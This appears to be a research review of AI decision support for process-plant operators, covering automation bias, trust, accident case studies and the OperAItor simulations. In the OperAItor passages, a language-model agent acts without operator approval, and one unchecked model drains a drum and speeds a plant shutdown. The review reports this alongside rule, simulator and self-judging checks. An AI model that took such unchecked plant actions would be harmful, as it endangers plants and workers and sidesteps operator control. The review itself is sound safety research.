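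### Experiments on a simulated formaldehyde plant

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested control-room suggestions in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The study divided 92 people, mainly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23. The first group had unfiltered alarms and paper procedures. The second had the same procedures, but with less critical alarms filtered out. The third had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the same setup as the third plus suggestions from an AI system.

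Every participant faced three scenarios. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and participants had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a backup that was slow to start. In the third, a cooling fault set off an alarm flood and threatened to overheat the reactor. Participants had to keep the temperature under control for 18 minutes, by which time a field operator was supposed to have fixed the fault.

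The suggestions in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) come from a Bayesian network that also includes the actions open to the operator and the cost of each outcome. It identifies the likely fault and recommends the action with the best expected result. A second program, which learned by trial and error, then picks an exact setting within the recommended range, such as a nitrogen flow of 5.6 cubic metres an hour in a range of 4 to 7.

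The suggestions made participants much faster in the two simpler scenarios. In the first, participants with suggestions took an average of 107 seconds to switch the faulty control to manual, compared with 276 seconds for those with only the on-screen procedures. In the second, the averages were 63 and 267 seconds. These differences were about 1.7 and 2.5 times the typical spread between participants. In the second scenario, participants with suggestions also switched to the backup supply sooner, after 155 seconds instead of 361.

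Part of this advantage came from earlier warning. According to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which uses the same simulator, the suggestion panel could show the root cause of a predicted failure before any alarm sounded. A system that works from the alarm log can suggest a cause only after an alarm has sounded.

In the alarm flood, the suggestions made almost no difference. Amazu and colleagues found that the group with suggestions acknowledged more alarms but did not differ significantly in errors, consequences or the number of alarms. It may even have done slightly worse. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give average response times in this scenario of 680 seconds with suggestions and 788 without. If they defined response time as Amazu and colleagues did, it is the time before the temperature rose sharply, so longer is better. The difference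 could easily be due to chance.

Filtering the alarms did help in the flood. When both groups used paper procedures, participants with filtered alarms held out longer and made fewer errors than those with unfiltered alarms, although their temperature settings were less accurate. The researchers made about 30 comparisons between each pair of groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Still, the results give plants some reason to clean up their alarms before buying a suggestion system.

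Mietkiewicz and colleagues also measured situation awareness, meaning how well people understand the plant's present state and what will happen next. Participants with suggestions scored lower when questioned during the scenarios. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally, so people may not notice that they have lost track of the plant. Overall workload was about the same with and without suggestions, and only frustration was clearly lower with them. This is weaker support for reduced workload than the paper's abstract implies.

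Participants' ratings of the support did not match how well they performed either. In questionnaires from the 92-person experiment, the group with filtered alarms and paper procedures rated its procedural support slightly higher on average than the other groups rated theirs.

The two papers should probably count as one experiment. Both compare 21 people with suggestions and 21 without on the same simulator, so they seem to share participants. The researchers did not deliberately give participants a wrong suggestion to see who would follow it. The results mainly cover the top row of the two-by-two table and come from students who had never run a plant.

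### Experiments in nuclear control rooms

The nuclear industry has tested diagnosis aids for decades, sometimes with professional operators. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports a 1991 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, a research centre in Norway. Nuclear operators worked in a simulator of an entire plant and its controls, using a Japanese program called DISKET that diagnosed faults from hand-written rules. The program improved their diagnoses and affected how they solved problems.

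Qing Tao compared nuclear emergency procedures at three levels of automation: on paper, in electronic form and on a computer that did more of the work. More automation improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered situation awareness. Situation awareness also fell in the formaldehyde experiment, though the tasks were quite different.

*A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, which tested a diagnosis program on a nuclear plant simulation, describes two opposite risks. Operators may have too little to do because they only follow advice, or too much because they have one more system to understand and check.

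### What happens when the diagnosis is wrong

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) planted a wrong diagnosis to see how people would handle it. Their participants were 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, work that resembles a process operator's. When a valve stuck or leaked or a sensor failed, the students had to identify which of nine faults had occurred, order the right repair and control the system by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. They also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

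One group of 14 participants worked without help. The other three groups of 14 had an aid. For one group it only named the fault, for another it also listed the necessary actions, and for the third it named the fault and carried out the actions once the participant agreed. The aid was right about the first 18 faults and wrong about the 19th. The researchers had warned participants beforehand that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

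When the aid was right, participants who had it ordered the correct repair almost every time, compared with 91% of the time for the unaided group. The aided participants were also faster and reported less workload. When the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 aided participants (43%) ordered the wrong repair. Only one of the 14 unaided participants got the same fault wrong, so the aid probably caused most of these errors. Because the sample was small, the true error rate with a wrong suggestion could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 58%.

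Earlier experiments by Manzey's group with the same kind of task found rates from 21% to 75%. In the 2012 experiment, the rates for the three types of aid were 43% (six people), 50% (seven) and 36% (five), so the type of aid made no detectable difference.

The agreement rate would barely have distinguished participants who caught the aid's error from those who missed it. A participant who followed all 19 diagnoses, including the wrong one, would have scored 100%, and one who rejected only the wrong one would have scored 95%.

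Despite the errors, the aid raised average accuracy. If w is the share of suggestions that are wrong, then:

accuracy with the aid = (1 − w) × r + w × c

Here r is the share of faults that people diagnose correctly when the suggestion is right, and c is the share when it is wrong. In this experiment r was about 1, and c was 0.57 if everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis found the right one. Unaided accuracy was 0.91, so people would have been equally accurate with and without the aid if 21% of its diagnoses had been wrong.

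That figure is only a rough guide for a plant, because people would probably check more carefully if the aid often failed, and the formula treats all errors as equally serious. In the earlier example of a program that rejects most novel floods, 2.6% of suggestions were wrong when 20 floods in 100 were novel, well below the break-even point, and 52% were wrong when 91 were novel, far above it. Even in the first case, the operator would gain accuracy on familiar failures and lose some on new ones.

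A wrong diagnosis also does more harm than a missing one. In a process-control simulation, people were slower and less accurate both when the diagnostic aid was wrong and when it stopped working, but their accuracy fell much further when it was wrong. This is another reason for a system to suggest no cause when its evidence is weak.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* reports similar results from an experiment on hospital care, in which an algorithm predicted whether patients were heading for an emergency. Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50–60%, but the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%, even when the display included data that contradicted them. These percentages are on the study's own scale, so they can't be compared with the 43% in Manzey's experiment.

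### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means paying too little attention to checking an automated system because one assumes it works. Automation bias means basing a decision on the system's advice instead of a thorough look at the evidence. The two overlap when someone accepts advice without checking it.

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which people do something wrong because the system recommended it, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no warning. In the cooling-water example, an operator makes the first kind of error by accepting "temperature controller fault" and leaving a clogged strainer in place, and the second by taking an empty suggestion box to mean that nothing serious has happened. A system that abstains must therefore make clear that it has found no cause, rather than no problem.

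In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises mainly when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in an alarm flood. They found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

In the experiment with 56 students, 18 followed a wrong diagnosis. Eleven of them had opened every reading they needed to check it, and the readings clearly contradicted it. The other seven had not checked it. Participants who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading. Those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right, as if they had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

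Manzey and colleagues followed this up with a second experiment on 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the participant had opened and what those readings had shown. The results suggest that errors of commission can happen in three ways: people may check too little, see the contradictory evidence but discount it, or open the readings without registering what they show.

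These findings limit what a plant can learn from its own records. A record that an operator opened the cooling-water trend before accepting a suggestion doesn't prove the operator noticed the flow falling. Requiring operators to confirm that they have checked may also achieve little, because 11 people in the experiment had completed the checks.

Participants also checked slightly less when checking was harder. They made 97.6% of the necessary checks for faults that needed only two readings, and 91.1% for the most complex faults, which also required them to test the system's response to an action. They were most likely to skip these tests when using the aid that carried out the repair procedure itself. Checking was fairly easy in this experiment because each fault had known symptoms and participants had practised finding them. In a real flood, the operator may not know which of hundreds of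 readings would expose a wrong suggestion.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Researchers use "degree of automation" to describe how much of a task software does. It rises as software moves from collecting information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system that names a root cause analyses information, and one that also recommends a remedy helps to choose an action.

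Linda Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that a higher degree of automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also lowered situation awareness and made people perform worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the software moved from analysing information to choosing an action. That would be a reason to separate the suggested cause from the suggested remedy, so that the operator has to think between the two.

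Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Sarter and Schroeder's (2001) experiment on pilots, as described by Manzey and colleagues, fits the pattern. One version of an aid showed pilots whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail, and another also showed a recommended action. Both versions improved decisions when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the drop was larger when the aid recommended an action.

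Other evidence goes against the lumberjack effect. Manzey and colleagues expected more errors of commission with more automation but found no difference. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the effect with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator. They did not find the predicted trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question why design advice still relies on a model that predicts so poorly in complex work.

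Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear experiment was not a fair test. Some of them have since accepted that the meta-analysis lacked studies with real operators in complex settings. Studies with professional crews also tend to be small, so they can miss a moderate effect.

The dispute is about whether wrong suggestions do more damage as the degree of automation rises, and nothing in it shows that operators are safe from them. The 43% of students who followed a wrong diagnosis included some whose aid only named the fault. Separating the cause from the remedy is probably still worthwhile because it takes little effort, but the evidence that it would help in a control room is mixed.

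### How operators learn when to trust a system

John Lee and Katrina See gave the best-known account of trust in automation in 2004. They describe trust as well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads people to over-rely on the system, and too little leads them to leave a useful system unused. They also distinguish calibration from resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust changes when the system's capability changes, and specificity is whether trust varies between the system's functions or over time.

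An operator's trust can be well calibrated on average and still lack specificity. A system that is right in 97% of its suggestions may be almost perfect on pump failures and wrong every time it names a known cause for a novel flood. An operator who trusts it at 97% has judged its overall accuracy correctly but trusts it too much in a novel flood. Each correct suggestion about a pump adds to that trust, even though it doesn't show how the system would handle a broken pipe.

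According to Lee and See, people base trust on a system's past performance, on how it works and on what its designers intended it to do. The system has no past performance on new failures, so the operator has to know how it works, for example that it can only name causes on a fixed list.

Operators see few errors to learn from. The chance that someone sees no wrong suggestion in n suggestions is:

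(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose 2.6% of suggestions are wrong and an operator on one shift team sees 40 suggestions in a year. The chance that all 40 are right is 35%. If maintenance staff confirm the cause in only ten of the 40 cases, and those ten are typical, the chance that the operator learns of no errors rises to 77%. Many operators would finish the year believing that the system had never been wrong.

Operators can also misjudge a suggestion when they never learn what caused the alarms. If an operator cuts the feed to an overheating reactor because of a wrong diagnosis and the alarms stop, the diagnosis appears to have been right. An operator who rejects a correct suggestion may go on believing it was wrong if the plant recovers anyway.

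Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops. In the first, right suggestions increase trust, the operator checks less, and nothing bad happens, so the operator checks even less. In the second, a failure reduces trust and leads to more checking. Their second experiment compared people who had received a wrong diagnosis at the start with people who hadn't, after 5 or 20 right diagnoses. Failures had a stronger effect than reliable performance. Earlier research they cite found that even one failure can considerably reduce trust.

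The stronger effect of failures can help or harm. In the earlier experiments by Manzey's group, participants who had seen the aid fail during training relied less on unchecked diagnoses, so a few planned failures could make operators more careful. But an operator who remembers one embarrassing mistake may start to ignore suggestions that are right nine times out of ten. An early error on an easy flood may damage trust more than most, because the operator can see that the suggestion is wrong and may conclude that the system is worse on hard floods.

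### Language-model assistants

Research on language-model assistants for operators has so far mostly tested the models' answers or asked for users' opinions, and neither measures how much operators rely on the assistants. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a model that received 31 live measurements from a laboratory test loop. In a case study, the model correctly attributed the loop's lack of power to a fully inserted control rod rather than a fault. It also flagged impossible readings, such as negative flows, and recommended moving the rod in steps of 5%. The case study shows that a model can give sensible guidance in one planned start-up, but it does not show what an operator would do with bad guidance during an upset.

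*Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025) tested an assistant that uses equipment manuals to answer questions. Three people with experience of manufacturing equipment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory rated its answers to six questions. A test this small can reveal obvious faults, but it includes far too few people to estimate how often operators would follow a wrong answer.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) measured trust directly, although in planning tasks outside a control room. The correctness of the plans was a key influence on people's trust. Adding explanations to a language model's plans made no significant difference to trust. The explanations may still have been useful, because a good explanation should raise trust in correct plans and lower it in wrong ones, and the two effects could cancel out in an average.

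Participants in that study could judge whether a plan worked. Judging whether a suggested root cause is correct is much harder during an alarm flood, and sometimes the operator has only a fluent explanation to judge it by. The finding that trust depends on correctness may therefore not hold in a control room.

In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) describe their design for an interface that shows several candidate diagnoses and leaves the decision to the operator. They expect trust in diagnostic models to take a long time to build. The paper does not cover the interface's effect on operators.

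### Experience and loss of skill

Most of these experiments used students, and it is unclear whether experienced operators would do better. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, collects data from both licensed operators and novices, and notes that each source has strengths and weaknesses. Novices are easier to recruit in large numbers, but licensed operators know what a real upset looks like.

Some evidence suggests that expertise helps. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which experts gave more attention to the cues that revealed a failure, and more attention was associated with better decisions. An experienced operator may also know from memory that a controller fault would not make the cooling-water flow fall.

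But experience can also make people less watchful. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. It also describes the US Army's Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war, who followed the system's classification of friendly aircraft as threats although they had noticed errors in some of its displays. Experienced people may have a stronger habit of relying on automation because they have seen it work more often.

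Operators who receive a diagnosis every time may forget how to make their own. The 56-student experiment tested this by taking the aid away after two hours. Participants then diagnosed faults as accurately as before they had used it, and somewhat faster, probably because of practice. The only sign of lost skill was that participants whose aid had carried out the actions became slightly worse at keeping oxygen on target by hand, while the other aided groups improved.

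Two hours is too short to show what happens over years. Manzey and colleagues also cite an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) in which people took longer to make decisions after an automated aid was withdrawn, so thinking skills may decline when people rely on automation. If a suggestion system handled familiar floods well, operators would work alone mainly on novel floods, which are the hardest to diagnose, and would have had less practice on easier ones. Regular simulator sessions without suggestions could make up for some of the lost practice if they included faults the operators had not rehearsed.

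## What a wrong suggestion leads to

The harm from a wrong suggestion depends mainly on how the remedy for the suggested cause affects the plant and how much time the operator has left to respond. A wrong suggestion may do no damage, and even a correct one can lead to an accident.

### Wrong causes and unsuitable remedies

Suppose a suggestion system blames an overheating reactor on a feed surge and advises the operator to cut the feed, but the real cause is a clogged strainer in the cooling water. Cutting the feed reduces the heat either way, so the plant loses only some production. But the strainer stays clogged, and the temperature will climb again when the operator restores the feed. Harmless errors may be common. In 41 of the 42 episodes in which Alhazmi's language models intervened unnecessarily, the plant suffered no serious harm.

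A wrong diagnosis is much worse when the usual remedy for the assumed cause is dangerous under the real one. In November 2014, staff at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, had spent several days trying to clear blocked pipes outside a manufacturing building. They assumed a pressure problem was routine and unrelated to that work, and two workers went to drain liquid from pipes inside the building. The US Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Final Report into Fatal 2014 Incident at DuPont La Porte* (2019) explains that the pressure problem was related to the clearing work. The liquid was methyl mercaptan, and its toxic vapour filled the building. Both workers died, as did two of the four colleagues who came to help.

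The Chemical Safety Board blamed a flawed engineering design and a lack of safeguards, and its account mentions no suggestion system. But a system trained on the plant's alarm log would probably have suggested, with high confidence, draining the waste-gas pipes. According to a Board investigator, an incinerator installed in 2011 had caused frequent high-pressure events in those pipes, and draining them had become the operators' normal response. A log from those years would have shown many pressure alarms followed by draining, with little sign that draining could kill.

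In the September 1998 accident at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, the operators knew that hot oil had stopped circulating and spent hours trying to restart it. Meanwhile, cold liquid chilled a heat exchanger to about −48°C, far below its normal temperature. A Royal Commission concluded that the exchanger failed by brittle fracture, probably because hot oil flowed back into it. Two employees died and eight suffered serious injuries, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*. Restarting the oil, the obvious remedy for lost circulation, was unsafe once the exchanger was that cold. A stored remedy therefore needs conditions, such as a minimum exchanger temperature, that software can check against current readings.

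A correct suggestion can also arrive too late. In *OperAItor*, Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London simulated a chemical plant in which language models chose the response to faults. If the pump that returns liquid to the top of the distillation column fails, the plant stops 6.9 minutes later unless someone intervenes. In a separate test, the software detected this fault within two minutes. The slowest combination of model and safety check then took an average of 6.75 minutes to decide. At that speed, correct advice to start the standby pump would arrive after the shutdown. The researchers paused the simulated plant during each decision, so their results do not include this delay.

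### A better average can still lose more floods

Even a wrong suggestion that does no damage takes time to follow and reject. To take some invented figures, suppose an operator needs 12 minutes to diagnose a flood unaided, 4 minutes with a right suggestion and 18 minutes with a wrong one. If p is the share of suggestions that are right, then:

average time = 4p + 18(1 − p) = 18 − 14p

This equals the unaided 12 minutes when p is 6/14, so the system breaks even at an accuracy of about 43%. At 80% accuracy, the average falls to 6.8 minutes, which looks like a large improvement.

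But suppose the plant trips after 15 minutes. An unaided operator finds the cause in time in every flood. With suggestions, the operator is too late whenever the suggestion is wrong, so the plant loses one flood in five that unaided work would have saved. The result depends on the deadline:

| Time until the plant trips | Floods lost unaided | Floods lost with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100% | 20% |
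| 15 minutes | 0% | 20% |
| 20 minutes | 0% | 0% |

Unaided diagnosis times vary in a real control room. If operators working alone missed the 15-minute deadline in 30% of floods, suggestions would reduce losses to 20% of floods, but if they missed it in only 10%, suggestions would raise losses to 20%. A plant should therefore compare how often operators miss the deadline with and without suggestions, as well as their average times.

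If the system could recognise the 20% of floods it gets wrong and abstain from suggesting a cause for them, the average would fall to 5.6 minutes and the operator would meet the 15-minute deadline every time.

A wrong remedy can also bring forward the deadline, which the example treats as fixed. In one *OperAItor* scenario, a drum began to leak ten minutes into the simulation. With no intervention, the plant stopped at about 46 minutes. A language model acting unchecked lowered the drum's target level, which drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped at about 23 minutes. An operator who needed 20 minutes to find the leak would have had enough time only if the model had not acted.

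### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 shows how a mistaken diagnosis can make a harmful action look right. The operators reached the diagnosis themselves, with no machine-learned system involved. They relied on misleading instruments, and the official inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), judged their training deficient.

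At 4 a.m., the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel still gave off heat that the cooling water had to carry away. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened on the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and water kept escaping. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed.

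About two minutes in, emergency pumps automatically began to inject 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The level in the pressuriser was rising, so the operators concluded that the system had plenty of water. They had learned in training not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control and the system might be damaged. Reducing the injection would have been sensible if their diagnosis had been correct. One of them switched off one pump and reduced the flow from the other, leaving less than 100 gallons a minute.

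In fact, the reactor was losing water. A few minutes later, the pressure was so low that water began to boil in the reactor, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressuriser. The water level there therefore kept rising after the operators cut the injection, which seemed to confirm that there was too much water. They then began to drain water from the system as well.

Other readings contradicted the diagnosis. The pressure was falling, which did not fit a system that was overfilling. The pipe downstream of the relief valve reached 285°F, although one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve. The operators had another explanation for that reading, because the pipe often ran hot from a small leak and the valve had just released hot water. At 4:11 a.m., an alarm signalled high water in the reactor building's sump. It was one of more than 100 alarms in the early stages,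 and the printer that recorded them ran more than an hour behind.

The relief valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve. By then, water no longer covered the top of the reactor core, which suffered severe damage. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the injection running, even with the valve stuck open.

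The operators could therefore have protected the core without knowing about the valve. Leaving the injection on would have risked a loss of pressure control and some damage if the system had been full, but cutting it while the system was leaking exposed the core. A suggestion system that evaluates each remedy only under the most likely cause misses this difference. Evaluating each remedy under every plausible cause is safer, especially when the top suggestion would switch off a protective system.

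In September 1977, before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency injection. There were no serious consequences, because the reactor was at only 9% power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's supplier warned in a memorandum that the same event at full power could damage the fuel, but no new instructions reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A system trained on the Davis-Besse log could have correctly matched the Three Mile Island alarms to the earlier event, then suggested the same wrong action as a remedy that had worked.

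### Checking the remedy before acting on it

Software can check a proposed action before anyone carries it out. Vyas and Mercangöz tested several kinds of check on a simulated acetone plant with 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. They created 20 scenarios from ten faults, half with a single fault and half with two or three. Without intervention, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop.

In each scenario, a language model received the measurements, alarms and likely faults and proposed up to three commands, such as starting a standby pump or cutting production. It acted as an agent, so its commands went to the simulated plant without an operator's approval. In one arrangement, the software checked only that the plant could execute the command. In another, the same language model judged its own proposal in a second call. The others used fixed rules, a simulator that predicted the next 30 minutes, or both.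 The rules checked, for example, whether the agent was authorized to take the action, whether measurements supported the action and whether it followed the required procedure.

These are the numbers of plant stops in the main comparison:

| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language model as judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulator | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
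| Fixed rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulator | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

With checks, the three larger models had five to eight stops, compared with 18 without intervention. But each had seven stops without checks, so most of the improvement came from the models' actions rather than the checks. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops could be due to chance.

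The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, benefited most from the fixed rules, which cut its stops from 13 to seven. In the four scenarios in which a single pump failed, the model did nothing without the rules, but with them it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. The rules required it to fill in a structured record of its evidence and reasons, and it received feedback when the software rejected a proposal. This process may have helped by prompting the model to act, rather than by blocking bad actions. The language-model judge did not help the model, and a model reviewing its own proposal may well repeat its original error.

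Checks made a clearer difference when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes for as long as a fault lasted. The plant stopped nine times without checks, five times with the simulator, five with the rules, and 11 with the judge. In one unchecked run, the valve that vents hydrogen from the reactor lost capacity. The model repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure target, which eventually drained a drum elsewhere in the plant. The plant stopped at about 237 minutes, after the original fault had ended. The simulator could predict effects beyond the reactor, so checking with it led to a different action that kept the plant running.

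In four scenarios, the distillation column's condenser lost most of its cooling, and no single action that the researchers evaluated kept the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might have worked. If nothing works, the best advice is to prepare for a controlled shutdown, but a system that has to attach a recovery action to every cause can't give that advice.

The simulator results are optimistic because the simulator was an exact copy of the plant, including its current state. A real plant's simulator contains errors. The simulator used to train the Three Mile Island operators could not reproduce the conditions they faced in the accident. Fixed rules need no simulation and are faster, with GPT-5 nano taking an average of 28 seconds per decision with the rules and 118 seconds with the simulator. But an action can satisfy every rule and still harm the plant.

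*OperAItor* does not show how operators would use such checks. An operator might catch a bad action that the software had passed, or might examine it less carefully because it had passed. Simple checks still seem worth adding to a suggestion system. For instance, software can confirm that the standby pump is available before displaying a suggestion to start it.

### Logs that confirm their own errors

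A wrong suggestion can also lead to more wrong suggestions in later floods if operators copy it into the shift notes and it becomes a training label. This can happen even if every label was correct when the plant installed the system.

In the cooling-water example, 40 past floods began with the temperature and pressure alarms. A controller fault caused 30 of them and a clogged strainer caused ten, so the early suggestion was always "controller fault". Suppose 40 more such floods occur in the next year, with the same mix of causes. Maintenance staff find the clogged strainer in four of the ten strainer floods, but operators copy the suggestion and log the other six as controller faults.

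The log now attributes 66 of 80 floods (82.5%) to the controller, although the true share is still 75%. After another year like this, the logged share is 102 of 120 (85%). The system's confidence in its wrong answers rises without any new evidence for them. Scored against the latest year's labels, its early suggestions are correct in 36 of 40 floods (90%), although only 30 (75%) were actually correct.

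*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies the same process in general form. A program trains on examples labelled by people, then repeatedly labels some new examples itself and retrains on the enlarged collection. In an experiment with classifiers, retraining improved accuracy but increased bias. In a plant, the system's overall accuracy could likewise rise as the data grows while it increasingly favours certain causes.

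*Data Feedback Loops* assumes that the program's answers don't affect the new cases it receives. This assumption is reasonable for software that tags photographs, because the tags are unlikely to change which pictures people take. In a plant, a suggestion can change the flood. If the operator shuts down the reactor and its cooling water because the system suggested a controller fault, the low-flow alarm that would have revealed the clogged strainer may never sound. An engineer who later reads the log will see what looks like a controller fault, even without knowing what the system suggested.

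The most important precaution is to record the suggested cause and the confirmed cause in separate fields, and to leave the confirmed cause blank until there is independent evidence, such as a repair record. Engineers can then leave unconfirmed floods out of the training data. In the example, if maintenance staff confirmed the cause in 40% of both kinds of flood, the new year would add 12 controller faults and four clogged strainers, which preserves the true ratio of three to one.

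Training on confirmed causes works less well if some faults are easier to confirm than others. A broken controller may go to the workshop, whereas someone may rinse a strainer without recording it. The plant can reduce this imbalance by fully investigating a random sample of alarm floods and asking an engineer who has not seen the model's suggestions to diagnose them. It should also keep a set of independently confirmed floods out of training and use them to test accuracy. These precautions are based on how suggestions can feed back into the training data, and their effect on real alarm logs is uncertain.

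### The public record of incidents

A news search found no public incident in which a machine-learned suggestion system misled control-room operators. This is weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because the search did not cover accident databases and the products are new. Honeywell, for example, released a language-model assistant for operators in April 2026, after pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies (Automation World, *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology*, 2026).

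Many incidents would also be hard to recognise. If a wrong suggestion delays an operator by six minutes and the unit trips, the plant may record an ordinary shutdown caused by an equipment fault. Companies seldom publish reports on shutdowns that injure nobody, and an investigator may attribute the delay to operator error without checking what the screen showed.

After an accident, investigators need a record of the system's suggestions to establish whether those suggestions contributed to it. At Three Mile Island, the alarm printer jammed and lost information, but a separate data recorder preserved much of what investigators needed. The reactor's supplier had installed the recorder temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed it, and the nuclear regulator did not require one. A plant with a suggestion system can save every suggestion with its time, stated confidence and input data,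 along with what the operator did next.

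## Showing an uncertain suggestion under time pressure

An operator in an alarm flood may have only a few seconds to look at a suggestion. How the screen presents it affects what the operator does and how much time is left to do it. Most experiments on this recruited volunteers online and asked them to judge pictures, sentences or puzzles. One tested pathologists, and another tested chemical engineering students on a simulated plant. Only the studies in nuclear simulators used control-room operators, so the other results can help designers choose what to try but can't show how large the effects would be in a real flood.

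### One cause or a short list

A single cause is the quickest to read but hides the alternatives. In the cooling-water example, an operator who sees only "temperature controller fault" has little reason to check the water flow. A prediction set gets longer when the evidence is weak, so its length also gives the operator a rough idea of how uncertain the suggestion is.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether varying the list's length helps. They gave 450 online volunteers one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying emotions in online comments, or sorting names in sentences into categories. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the program's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a prediction set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

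On all three tasks, volunteers with prediction sets were more accurate than those with three fixed answers. On the emotion task, for example, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4%. Prediction sets helped most when they contained only one answer. A less efficient method increased the average length of the emotion sets from 2.49 answers to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. The sets did not consistently save time.

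The program's first choice was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, so people did worse with its help than the program did alone. A person given a list still has to choose from it, and may choose badly. Operators are probably better placed to choose than these volunteers, because they can look at measurements and call colleagues in the field.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested unfamiliar cases too. Their 599 online volunteers named what was in 16 images, 12 of which the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost. These changes made the program much less accurate. The table shows how often volunteers were right on the hardest altered images:

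| What volunteers saw | Images with shorter sets | Images with longer sets |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| One suggestion | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Ten suggestions | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

In both columns, people with a single suggestion did worse than people with none. People with prediction sets did not do worse than people with no help, but they did better only on images with shorter sets. The shorter sets contained an average of 30 names and the longer ones 91, too many to read in an alarm flood. On easy altered images, people did best with a single suggestion, getting 89.6% right compared with 79.5% with prediction sets.

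The altered images still showed objects the program had been trained on, so they resemble a known fault in an unfamiliar operating mode more than a novel flood.

These results favour showing one cause when the evidence clearly supports it and two or three when it doesn't. If the list would be longer, the system should probably abstain. The operator also needs to know which cause to consider first. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is not fully defined. A guarantee that a list contains the true cause in 90% of floods does not indicate how likely each listed cause is.

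Straitouri and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people be allowed to choose only from the list. Zhang and colleagues report that a later experiment found this tended to make decisions more accurate when the program was well calibrated. In a control room, this restriction would be dangerous because when a flood has a new cause, every permitted answer is wrong. The list should always include an option for another cause.

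### Numbers, words and graded signals

A percentage is precise, but it is useful only if the program is well calibrated. Words such as "likely" are quick to read, but people interpret them differently. A count, such as "30 of 40 similar floods", is a good compromise. It gives the same 75% as "3 of 4" but shows that more evidence supports it. The count should include only floods whose cause someone has confirmed.

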